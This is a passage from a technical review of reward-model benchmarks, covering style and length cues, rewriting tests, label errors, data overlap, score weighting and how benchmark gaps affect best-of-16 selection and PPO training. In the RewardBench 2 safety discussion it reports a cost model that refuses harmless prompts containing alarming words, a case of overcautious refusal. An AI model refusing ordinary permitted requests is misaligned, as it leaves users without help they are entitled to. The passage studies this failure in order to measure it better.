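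In the forum experiment, the 72B model scored higher than the 7B on tests of human preference only after style control was applied. The adjustment made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed written guidelines, but a large one on Chatbot Arena votes and on RMB's GPT-4 labels. Its effect also grew with model size and training, as the models came to depend less on style while the labels stayed the same. On the GPT-4 labels, the 72B model remained slightly behind the 7B even after the adjustment. Wang and colleagues suspect that these labels reflect other preferences that the four features don't capture.

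The table shows how style control affects the gap, in percentage points, between the same two backbones after ordinary preference training. OffsetBias is a set of pairs in which the wrong answer is well written but off topic or mistaken.

| Test | HelpSteer2, before → after control | UltraFeedback, before → after | RLHFlow, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes (PPE) | 0.2 → 1.4 | 1.2 → 1.9 | 2.1 → 2.0 |
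| Factual errors in chat (RM-Bench) | 25.6 → 2.7 | 13.6 → 0.0 | 20.2 → 3.5 |
| Well-written wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 12.5 → 4.3 | 11.5 → 5.6 | 9.6 → 4.5 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 6.8 → 6.7 | 6.6 → 6.8 | 11.0 → 11.1 |

On Chatbot Arena votes, style control adds about a point to the larger model's lead in two cases and nothing in the third. It removes at least half of the gap on the two tests with flawed answers. It barely changes the gap in knowledge, so length and formatting do not explain the smaller model's disadvantage there.

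The shrinking gaps suggest that the 7B model judged the flawed answers about as well as the 72B model, but that its scores also reflected a stronger preference for style. The gaps could also have shrunk because of answer length. In the RM-Bench chat pairs that Wang and colleagues used, the wrong answers average 489 tokens and the right ones 423. The regression is fitted and tested on the same 129 pairs, so it can learn that shorter answers are usually right. That would raise both models' accuracy and could hide a real difference in their ability to find errors. After training on HelpSteer2, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 78.3%, and we cannot tell how much of that increase came from length alone. Fitting the regression with α set to zero, so that it predicts the labels from style only, would show this.

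### Easy, normal and hard comparisons in RM-Bench

RM-Bench deals with style in the answers themselves, so it needs no regression. Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o strip the formatting from its usual answers to get the detailed versions, and summarise those to get the concise ones. The nine comparisons per prompt fall into three groups:

| Group | Style | Comparisons per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | right answer is more elaborate | 3 |
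| Normal | both have the same style | 3 |
| Hard | wrong answer is more elaborate | 3 |

According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model that judges content scores well on all three kinds of comparison, while one that relies on length or formatting scores well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones.

InternLM2-7B-reward scored 85.4% on easy comparisons, where the right answer is more elaborate, 70.7% on normal comparisons, and 45.1% on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. If style had no effect, all three scores would be close to 70.7%. Across the easy and hard comparisons together, the model chose the more elaborate answer 70% of the time and the right answer 65% of the time, so its choices followed style more closely than correctness.

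If the order of the two answers is random, the easy score minus the hard score is also the phi coefficient between the model's choices and style, because the easy and hard groups are the same size. This gives 0.854 − 0.451, or 0.40. Phi between the model's choices and correctness is 0.854 + 0.451 − 1, or 0.31.

The average hides large differences between domains. In chat, the 7B model scored 92.7% on easy comparisons and 20.0% on hard ones. In code, it scored 76.3% on easy comparisons, 50.0% on normal ones and 22.8% on hard ones, so it apparently relied only on style. In mathematics, it scored 75.5% on easy comparisons and 67.0% on hard ones, so style had little effect on its judgments.

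These differences are partly due to how much the styles differ in length. In chat, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the elaborate wrong ones 489. In code, the averages are 503 and 658, so a hard comparison tests a length preference far more strongly in chat than in code. Even so, the 7B model's score in code fell by more than half from easy to hard comparisons.

### Does size reduce the effect?

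The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are the best evidence on size, because Liu and colleagues trained them all on the same data. The table also includes three older, larger models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 24.2 |
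| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 33.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 23.7 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| Earlier Skywork, 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 44.4 |

The smallest Qwen3 model trails the largest by 1.6 points on easy comparisons, 7.7 on normal ones and 15.3 on hard ones. A benchmark whose better answers are usually the more elaborate ones would resemble the easy comparisons and therefore miss most of this gap.

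The smaller difference between easy and hard scores in the 8B models could mean that they have a weaker preference for style, or that they judge content better and so lose fewer pairs to the same preference. Converting each accuracy p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), roughly separates the two explanations, because effects add on that scale in the Bradley–Terry model. Half the distance between the easy and hard values estimates the effect of style, and the normal value estimates the ability to judge content. From 0.6B to 8B in the Qwen3 family, the style effect falls from 1.02 to 0.79, while the content value rises from 1.27 to 1.79. From 1B to 8B in the Llama family, the style effect falls from 1.02 to 0.81, and the content value rises from 1.38 to 2.94. So the preference for style shrinks by about a fifth, and better judgement of content accounts for most of the improvement on hard comparisons.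 These estimates are approximate because they treat averages over four quite different domains as if they came from one.

Large models have the same weakness. The difference between scores on easy and hard comparisons is larger for the two 70B models and the 27B model in the table than for the 0.6B model. Nemotron-340B, the largest model that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, scored 56.1% on hard comparisons overall and 43.0% on hard mathematics comparisons.

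Among older models, the difference does not consistently shrink as size increases. It falls from 40.3 points in the 7B InternLM2 model to 31.9 in the 20B one. In the SteerLM series, it falls from 39.0 points at 13B to −6.0 at 70B, so the larger model slightly favours plain answers. But in two Tulu 2.5 models trained on UltraFeedback, it rises from 15.1 points at 13B to 32.9 at 70B.

Training data had a larger effect than size. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested four 13B Tulu models, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different source. Scores on easy and hard comparisons differed by 16.1 points for the model trained on Nectar, a collection ranked by GPT-4, and by 19.5 for the one trained on Anthropic's conversations. The difference was 63.0 points for StackExchange and 71.5 for Chatbot Arena votes. The Chatbot Arena model scored only 54.2% on normal comparisons, so it had learned little except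 style. Comparing how much models rely on style therefore requires matching their training data too.

Combining RM-Bench scores from different papers is also risky. Liu, Yao and colleagues give InternLM2-20B 50.7% on hard comparisons, while Liu and colleagues, in the Skywork evaluation, give it 62.8%. That gap is larger than the one between the 7B and 20B models in the first paper.

### Rewriting tests

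Length and formatting are only the best-known cues. A researcher can look for others without listing them in advance by rewriting the prompt and answers in ways that should not change which answer is better, then checking whether the model's choice changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of rewriting to RewardBench. Some use templates, such as adding ten quotation marks to each side of the prompt and both answers. Others imitate everyday noise, including typing errors, speech recognition mistakes and paraphrases by a language model. The rest are specific to a domain, such as renaming the variables when both answers are programs.

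The clearest result comes from RewardBench's mathematics problems, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When researchers swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. Pan's small encoders matched a 70B model on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which include these problems, so repeating the swap with them would be a useful check on that result.

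Wu and colleagues also trained a standard reward model from a Llama 3 backbone on HelpSteer2 and broke down its accuracy by domain.

| Domain | Original | Rewritten | Drop, all rewritings | Drop, paraphrase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 4.9 |

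Reasoning shows the largest drop overall, but it also has the most hostile rewritings. One of them adds the comment "bad" to each line of the correct program and "good" to each line of the wrong one. With paraphrases alone, reasoning drops least and safety most. The drops therefore show which domain is most fragile only if every domain undergoes the same rewriting. Even paraphrases are not perfectly neutral, since the language model that writes them can accidentally change the meaning.

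Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller and larger models suffer similar drops. They tested seven reward models that output scores (one with 3 billion parameters, four with 8 billion and two with 20 to 30 billion) and three language models acting as judges, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All ten came from the top of the RewardBench ranking and had different training data. One 3B model is too little evidence to say how compact reward models behave, and choosing top-ranked models may have left out small ones that were unusually fragile. The results do show that a large backbone gives little protection against these drops. The scoring model that did best on the original items lost first place among the seven after 18 of the 28 rewritings.

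Rewriting is most useful as a diagnostic when both models in a matched comparison score the same items before and after the rewrite. Suppose a full-scale model falls from 95% to 90% and a compact one from 94% to 75%. The domain gap grows from 1 point to 15, which suggests the compact model's original score depended on a cue that the rewriting removed. If both fall by the same amount, the original gap has some other cause, or both models depend on the cue equally.

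Training can reduce this fragility without changing the size of the backbone. Wu and colleagues trained a second version of their model with an added penalty whenever an answer and its paraphrase received different scores. Its accuracy dropped on rewritten items by 7.9 points in chat, 8.7 in chat hard and 15.8 in reasoning, and it also coped better with kinds of rewriting absent from its training. However, it was 1.7 to 5.7 points less accurate than the first version on the original items, and in safety it was slightly less accurate even on the rewritten ones.

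### Finding cues automatically

A rewriting test detects only the cues its designer thought to change. Recent methods search for cues instead. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for simple features of a text that predict its label, and applies this search to RewardBench 2 without using a reward model. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest features concerned length or formatting rather than particular words, and they mostly indicated rejected answers. A reward model that favours long answers should do badly on Focus, which is consistent with the 15.8% that EvalForge's small DeBERTa encoder scored. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal predicted an answer's label without error. In precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate cues was significant, although there could be cues that the method's features cannot express.

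These results show which cues a model could exploit, but not whether it does. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from a model's own scores. It used 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B to generate possible explanations for the model's preferences, tested them on altered answers and identified six likely biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. RM-Bench had already shown that this model depends heavily on style, with 88.6% accuracy on easy comparisons and 34.9% on hard ones, but it could not have revealed the biases involving prestigious-sounding language and numerical uncertainty. Further training against the six biases improved the results of all three tested reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their accuracy on JudgeBench.

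Correcting for one cue can leave others in place or make them more important. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias shifts training pressure to other features that also raise the score, such as politeness or hedging. A compact model that no longer favours long answers therefore needs testing for reliance on other cues before its new scores count as evidence of better judgement.

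## How a benchmark's design can hide or create a failure

In Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench results, a reward model with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone scores 76.4% on reasoning, while a 7-billion-parameter one from the same developer scores 73.6%. When the score is split by subject, the larger model leads by 14.6 points on the code pairs but trails by 20.2 on the mathematics pairs. A larger network has no obvious reason to be that much worse at mathematics, so the more likely cause is how the benchmark makes its mathematics pairs. Such design choices can shrink, widen or reverse a gap between domains.

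### Reading the answers together or apart

RewardBench's official procedure has a reward model score each answer separately, then compares the two scores. Pan's small encoders read both answers in one input and predict which is better. Reading both together can make the task easier. If two solutions reach different results, at least one is wrong, and a model that reads both can look for the step where they diverge. A model that reads one solution alone has to check every step and produce a score comparable with the other solution's. Reading both answers also makes it easier to tell which is longer or tidier, so higher accuracy in this format may not mean better judgement.

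Two reward models in RewardBench's results allow a rough comparison, since both have 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbones. FsfairX scores each answer separately, while RLHFlow's pair-preference-model reads both answers together.

| Domain | Scored separately | Read together |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Chat hard | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Code | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Mathematics | 77.9% | 94.9% |

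Only mathematics shows a large difference, 17 points, and this is not necessarily due to the format, because the two models may have had different training data. But the lack of any gain in code makes some sense. The right and wrong programs often differ by only one or two tokens, so when a model scores them separately, most of its errors affect both scores equally and cancel out. Two mathematics solutions can differ in every line, so fewer of the errors may cancel.

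TinyRM's 400-million-parameter reasoning specialist, which read both answers together, scored 91.2% on reasoning, level with a 70-billion-parameter model that scored each answer separately. Mathematics makes up half of the reasoning score. As an illustration, if reading both answers together gained TinyRM 17 points in mathematics too, scoring them separately would have given it about 83% on reasoning, about 8 points behind the larger model. Testing TinyRM both ways on the same pairs would show how much of the tie depends on the format.

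The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) allows a comparison with the backbone held fixed. It has 1,097 items, each with four answers in different styles. Language models wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer. In one item about armed robbery, the terse, formal answer suits a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, and the casual, wordy answer suits one asking for an explanation for teenagers. The table shows pairwise accuracy for three language models not specially trained as reward models.

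| Language model | Each answer rated alone | All four ranked together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.8% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.1% | 69.8% |

Ranking the answers together instead of rating each one alone raises accuracy by 12 to 15 points. Much of this gain may come from avoiding ties, since two equal ratings count as an error. Ties would also explain how the 7B model fell below 50%. When Zhou and Li scored answers by the probability the 7B model gave to particular words, which rarely produces ties, it reached 66.8%. The gap between the 7B and 235B models depends on the answer format used for each. It is 14.3 points if both rate answers alone, 11.5 if both rank them together, and 3.0 if the 7B model is scored by probabilities while the 235B model ranks.

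Ranking answers together makes the order less stable when a prompt is reworded. The 7B model gave the same order for all three wordings of a prompt in only 1.6% of cases, and the 235B model did so in 16.3%. An 8B Skywork reward model, which scores answers separately, did so in 58.0%.

### Human solutions against machine errors

The table adds two model families that, like the Gemma models, get worse at RewardBench's mathematics pairs as model size increases. Both were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. An answer's score then depends on how much more probable the training has made it.

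| Smaller and larger model | Mathematics, smaller | Mathematics, larger | Code, smaller | Code, larger | Reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma reward models, 2B and 7B | 73.4% | 53.2% | 79.4% | 94.0% | −2.8 |
| Tulu 2, 7B and 70B | 63.5% | 56.4% | 80.0% | 91.8% | 2.3 |
| Qwen1.5-Chat, 7B and 72B | 93.7% | 82.8% | 87.1% | 88.3% | −4.9 |

The Tulu models used the same training data at every size. The 13B version scores 60.2% in mathematics and 86.3% in code, which puts it between the other two in both subjects. The pattern does not hold for every model family, since Qwen models below 7B mostly score lower in mathematics than the 7B one. Still, the reasoning score alone hides a 12-point gap in code between the smallest and largest Tulu models.

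Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, trace the problem to who wrote the answers. Each mathematics pair in RewardBench contains a correct solution written by a person and an incorrect one written by GPT-4. People often skip steps, so the correct solutions tend to be shorter. A reward model that prefers short solutions will therefore do very well on these pairs without checking any mathematics, while one that prefers thorough solutions will do very badly.

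Larger models may do worse because they have learned to value complete reasoning. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question barely changed how reward models ranked solutions, while removing reasoning steps changed the rankings a lot. A terse human solution could therefore lose points for the steps it skips. Nobody seems to have tested whether this sensitivity grows with model size.

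Kim and colleagues built a replacement called RewardMATH, which has 483 problems, each with one right solution and nine wrong ones. According to *AceMath* (2024), the right solutions were written by humans and then rewritten by GPT-4. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that the wrong ones come from 14 language models. Most reward models that score over 90% on easier tests score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH, according to *AceMath*, while random guessing would score 10%.

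That drop is less severe than it looks, because RewardMATH also raises the number of wrong solutions from one to nine. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that picks the right solution 30% of the time against nine equally strong wrong ones would pick it about 79% of the time against just one of them. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) separates the two changes by pairing each right solution with one of its nine wrong ones, drawn at random, which restores a chance level of 50%. Its judges, which could use external tools, gained more over ordinary judges on these pairs than on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. RewardMATH may have its own cue to which solution is right, since GPT-4 rewrote all the right solutions while many models wrote the wrong ones.

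The effect of the new design is clearest in a compact reward model, OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. It scores 95.1% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, 28 points more than GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, but 60.0% in code, where GPT-4 Turbo scores 98.1%. Kim and colleagues found that on RewardMATH the Pythia model did worse than the reward model ranked lowest on RewardBench, so RewardBench had hidden a serious weakness in mathematics.

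### What this explains about the two encoders

The source of the answers could also explain why the older OpenAssistant DeBERTa encoder scores below chance in reasoning. Pan lists it at 38.5%, while Lambert and colleagues give 34.0%, the average of 4.3% in mathematics (19 of 447 pairs) and 63.7% in code. The encoder is therefore below chance only in mathematics. A model that knew no mathematics and had no relevant bias would get about half the pairs right, so this one must have responded to something that distinguishes the two kinds of solution. Reversing its choices would give 95.7% in mathematics, better than nearly every other model in the table.

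The encoder may plausibly prefer the longer, more detailed solutions, but no published test shows this. The code results suggest that something else may also be wrong. The encoder scored 0.6% on C++ and 100% on Python, with 164 pairs in each language. It also scored 100% on one chat-hard subset of 37 pairs and 0% on two others of 47 and 46 pairs. Either each subset contains a strong cue, or the test run had a fault. Until someone repeats the run, these scores are weak evidence about the encoder's ability to reason.

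The same cue may have helped TinyRM, but it cannot account for all of its 91.2%. Even if TinyRM got every mathematics pair right, it would have needed 82.4% in code to reach that average, or 87.2% if Pan weighted all reasoning pairs equally. The two programs in a code pair are almost identical, so a difference between human and machine writing would not help to tell them apart. TinyRM therefore seems to have learned something about code. It is unclear whether it also learned to judge mathematics. Separate scores for the two subjects would help answer this, and a test on RewardMATH would help more.

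Benchmarks that generate both answers the same way are less exposed to this problem. RM-Bench, in which one model wrote most of the right and wrong answers, is much harder in mathematics. Liu, Yao and colleagues report 59.8% for Nemotron-340B, although comparisons where style favours the wrong answer also lower that score.

### One wrong answer or several

Adding wrong answers usually widens the gap between two good reward models. Suppose the full-scale model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and the compact one 80%. With three wrong answers instead of one, the right answer has to win three comparisons. If errors in these comparisons were independent, the models would succeed

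0.9³ = 73% and 0.8³ = 51%

of the time, and the 10-point gap would become 22. The size of the effect depends on how accurate the models are. If p is pairwise accuracy, a small difference in p is multiplied by about 3p². That is 2.2 at 85% but only 1.3 at 66%, and below 58% the gap shrinks.

The errors are not independent, because all three comparisons involve the same right answer. A model that scores that answer too low is likely to lose several comparisons at once. With random scores, for example, the right answer wins each comparison half the time. If the comparisons were independent, it would win all three one time in eight. The true chance is one in four, because each of the four answers is equally likely to score highest.

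The Bradley–Terry model accounts for the same right answer appearing in every comparison. A pairwise accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so against three equally strong wrong answers the right one wins with probability 9 / (9 + 3), or 75%. At 80% accuracy, the probability is 4 / (4 + 3), or 57%. The gap is therefore 18 points, rather than the 22 points obtained by treating the comparisons as independent.

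The wrong answers may also differ in strength. If two are obviously wrong and the model scores the correct answer above the third only 70% of the time, its average pairwise accuracy is 90% and its best-of-4 accuracy is 70%. If all its errors instead fall on the same tenth of the prompts, its best-of-4 accuracy is 90%. A pairwise accuracy of 90% is compatible with a best-of-4 accuracy anywhere from 70% to 90%, and a pairwise accuracy of 80% with one from 40% to 80%. On best-of-4, our compact model could therefore trail the other model by as much as 50 points or lead it by as much as 10.

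RMGAP reports both measures for the same models and items. The two middle columns are predictions from the pairwise accuracy.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | If independent | Bradley–Terry | Actual best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 34.3% | 43.7% | 49.2% |
| URM, Llama 8B | 67.3% | 30.5% | 40.7% | 45.3% |
| Tulu 3 reward model, 8B | 62.7% | 24.6% | 35.9% | 39.3% |
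| Tulu 3 DPO, 8B | 55.4% | 17.0% | 29.3% | 31.1% |

Actual accuracy is higher than both predictions for every model, probably because the prompts vary in difficulty and errors cluster on the hard ones. The gap between the Skywork model and the Tulu reward model grows from 7.3 points to 9.9. We would expect an increase well short of doubling for models with pairwise accuracies between 60% and 70%. Qwen3-235B had the highest best-of-4 result of all 24 systems, 49.3%, but was slightly behind the Skywork model on pairs.

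Two domains with nearly the same pairwise accuracy can also differ on best-of-4. The Skywork model scores 73.1% on chat pairs and 73.2% on safety pairs, but on best-of-4 it scores 56.1% on chat and 53.4% on safety. Safety therefore looks slightly weaker than chat only on best-of-4.

RMGAP is a good check on style preferences because each of its four answers is the right one for some version of the request. A reward model that always favoured the longest answer would be right one time in four. But the labels mark which style suits a request, not which answer is correct, and the smallest model tested has 7 billion parameters. The benchmark therefore shows how the two measures relate, but not where compact reward models fail.

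### Ceilings and wrong labels

A benchmark cannot show a gap between models in a domain where they all score nearly perfectly. In RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, Stability AI's StableLM 2 models with 1.6 and 12 billion parameters both score 96.6%. The smaller model trails by 8.8 points in chat hard, 21.6 in reasoning and 24.3 in safety. These models may differ in more than size, but their equal chat scores clearly come from the test being too easy.

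Small differences near the ceiling can still matter. A compact model that scores 97% makes three times as many mistakes as a full-scale model that scores 99%. The odds of a correct choice also differ by a factor of about three, the same as between 50% and 75%. With only 358 chat pairs, though, the gap between the two models is about seven answers.

Wrong labels also compress gaps. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the models' own mistakes, a model with true accuracy a will agree with the labels in a share

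e + (1 − 2e)a

of the pairs. The gap between two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With 10% wrong labels, true accuracies of 90% and 80% become 82% and 74%, so a 10-point gap becomes 8. This affects chat more than mathematics or code, because people often disagree about which reply is better. Lambert and colleagues report that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on older preference test sets to between 60% and 70%. A small chat gap on such data is weak evidence that a compact model has kept its ability.

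Label errors can also reveal that a model relies on cues other than correctness. Kim and colleagues cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the source of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, are incorrect. If a fifth of the solutions labeled wrong were right, a model that judged only correctness would have to guess on those pairs and could expect to score no more than about 90%. The best model in the table scores 98.7%, so either RewardBench's labels are much more accurate than that or the model is using other cues.

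### Overlap with training data

A reward model can also score well because it saw the test prompts in training. Suppose 10% of a test's prompts leaked, and any model that saw them gets them all right. A compact model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 82% if it had seen them. Its gap to a full-scale model that has a true accuracy of 90% and had not seen them would shrink from 10 points to 8. If both models had seen them, the gap would be 9 points, and if only the full-scale model had, it would be 11.

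An earlier version of the Skywork preference data overlapped with benchmark prompts. TinyRM was trained on the cleaned version, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beats it by 5.5 points in reasoning. If the Skywork model was trained on the overlapping prompts, part of its lead may come from memorization, which would make the true gap smaller.

A model can still learn patterns specific to a benchmark after matching prompts are removed. For example, new problems may still have human solutions on one side of the comparison and machine solutions on the other. Wu and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain part of the recent gains on standard benchmarks. In their rewriting tests, small changes to the input sometimes pushed accuracy well below chance, which should not happen to a model that had learned to judge the content.

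### Merged scores and averages

Merging two kinds of item can hide a failure on one of them. Lambert and colleagues report that the OpenAssistant encoder scores 83.2% on ordinary chat but 22.8% on chat hard. Pan merges the two into one chat score without publishing the weights. Weighting by the number of pairs would give 49.4%, but Pan lists 82.8%, which suggests that chat hard gets little weight.

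Pan's reasoning and safety figures for this encoder also differ from the published ones by a few points, so they probably come from a later run. But if Pan's average weighted ordinary chat and chat hard by number of pairs, the encoder would need 69% on chat hard to reach 82.8%, even with a perfect score on ordinary chat. It seems more likely that the average gives ordinary chat most of the weight. If TinyRM's 78.8% is weighted the same way, it is weak mainly on ordinary chat, where a 1.6-billion-parameter decoder reaches 96.6%. That would count against the idea that misleading answers in chat hard explain TinyRM's low score.

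RewardBench's reasoning score gives the mathematics set and the code set equal weight, so each mathematics pair counts 2.2 times as much as a code pair. This increases the influence of the flawed pairs.

Malik and colleagues calculate the RewardBench 2 score as an unweighted average of six domains. The 102 Ties questions count as much as the 495 Focus prompts, so each Ties question has nearly five times the weight of a Focus prompt. This weighting can change which of two models scores higher. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model averages 75.8 and a newer 4-billion-parameter one averages 75.5, but the smaller model is ahead in factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics and Focus. The larger model leads by 2.0 points in safety and 15.2 in Ties. Without Ties, the smaller model's average would be 2.8 points higher than the larger model's.

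The Ties domain also widens the gap between small and large models trained on the same data. Without it, the gap between the Qwen3 Skywork models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters would fall from 16.9 points to 12.5. Weighting the domains equally is reasonable if they test equally important skills, but the average is a poor basis for choosing a reward model for factual answers.

### How the Ties score works

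The Ties score combines two conditions. Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the margin between the two groups must exceed the spread in scores among the right answers.

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6 and blue 3.9. If its highest-scored wrong answer is brown at 3.5, the first condition holds because even blue scores higher than brown. The second condition fails because the margin between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one is 0.4, which is smaller than the 1.1-point spread among the right answers. If brown scored 2.5, the margin would be 1.4 and both conditions would hold.

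The second condition is useful because a language model trained on scores that fail it would be rewarded more for saying "red" instead of "blue" than for avoiding "brown". The first condition means that small inconsistencies in a model's scores can greatly lower its result in this domain. With seven right and five wrong answers, the model must win all 35 comparisons between them. If these were independent, a model that won 99% of such comparisons would meet the condition 70% of the time, and one that won 97% would meet it 34% of the time. The comparisons share answers, so the real difference would be smaller, but a minor loss of accuracy in a compact model can still become a large gap in Ties.

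The score may also favour judges that give whole-number ratings, because such a judge can give every right answer a 10, which leaves no spread in those ratings. On RMGAP, however, equal ratings probably lowered the accuracy of models that rated each answer separately.

### What RewardBench 2 fixed and what it left

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to avoid several faults in the first version. Because most of its prompts were unpublished, no reward model released before the benchmark should have trained on them. The team also found no overlap between the prompts and twenty common language model evaluations. Twenty models generated most of the answers, and manual checks reduced about 3,000 prompts to 1,865.

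For mathematics, the team sampled ordinary model answers, used majority voting to find candidate items with one right and three wrong answers, and checked every item by hand. The right and wrong solutions now come from the same kind of source, which fixes the main fault of the old mathematics pairs. For precise instruction following, where a program checks the constraint, the team made sure that obeying the constraint had not made the right answer worse in other ways. Both domains are small, however.

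Factuality depends more on language models. Some answers contain errors that a model was told to make, while others are ordinary answers. Two language models judged each answer, and the team kept a label only when both models agreed. This probably removes many wrong labels, but it also removes answers that language models find hard to judge. A large reward model may make the same mistakes as the two judges and get credit for them, which would widen the gap between its score and a compact model's.

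In the Focus domain, the wrong answers are responses to altered prompts, and the team checked this method but not every item. The right and wrong answers come from different procedures, so they can differ in style as well as relevance. This may explain the length and formatting cues that *UNMASK* found in this domain.

Safety has a more basic limitation, which is that the correct choice is always to refuse. Each item has one response that declines the request and three that comply, and only one response can be right. A reward model that preferred refusals everywhere would therefore score very well. PKU's Beaver cost model, one of the reward models in the original RewardBench, scored 99% or more on three sets of prompts where refusal was right, but only 35.2% on harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The RewardBench 2 safety score would not reveal such a failure in a compact model,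 so it needs to be read together with results on harmless prompts.

Malik and colleagues also evaluated language models that act as judges differently from reward models that output scores. They tested each judge in two ways, by asking it to pick the best of four answers and by asking it to rate each answer alone, and reported the better result. This is a reasonable way to show what a judge can do, but it gives judges two chances where other reward models get one. When the full-scale model is a judge and the compact one outputs scores, this rule can only shift the comparison in the judge's favour.

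## What a benchmark gap means in use

A domain gap matters to a user only if it leads to worse results when the reward model is used. Researchers have studied two uses closely: choosing among finished answers and training a language model. A gap leads fairly directly to worse choices among answers, but in training, other properties of the reward model can matter more than its accuracy.

### Choosing among sixteen answers

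Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests. The tests covered mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), programming (HumanEval+), checkable instructions (IFEval), factual questions (PopQA), mixed reasoning, and chat. For each reward model, the team then calculated how well the language model would have done by giving only the answer that the reward model scored highest. This result, averaged over the tests, had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2.

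Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality correlated most strongly with selection results. Mathematics scores predicted results especially well on GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval+. A compact model that scores lower in mathematics may therefore also be worse at judging code, which the benchmark does not test. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests required the skills they measure. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict, so despite factuality's strong overall correlation, a high factuality score does not guarantee good choices on factual questions.

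The 113 reward models differed widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. Malik and colleagues publish both scores for 17 of their own models. Eight of these are closely related and scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, and among them the correlation is only about 0.35. Eight models are too few for a precise figure, but a difference of a few points in the average score is a poor guide to which of two similar models will choose better.

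How much a gap matters also depends on the language model that writes the answers. Suppose all 16 answers are right on 40% of prompts, all are wrong on 30%, and the other 30% have some of each. The reward model can make a difference only on the mixed prompts. If a full-scale reward model picks a right answer on 80% of those and a compact one on 60%, the 20-point gap shrinks to 6 points over all prompts. Malik and colleagues saw this effect when they tried stronger language models. So many answers were right that comparing reward models revealed little, and they settled on a weaker language model.

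### Seventeen training runs

The same team used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard RLHF algorithm, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, all with 8 billion parameters. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on the nine tests used to evaluate the results.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 selection | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the language model, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
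| The same, but deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, other training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark had almost no effect on the trained language model. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.5. The reward model that scored 49.8 was clearly the worst of the nine at selection, yet it trained the language model about as well as the others did. But the team reports the best checkpoint from each setup, so any damage a reward model did later in training would not be apparent in these results.

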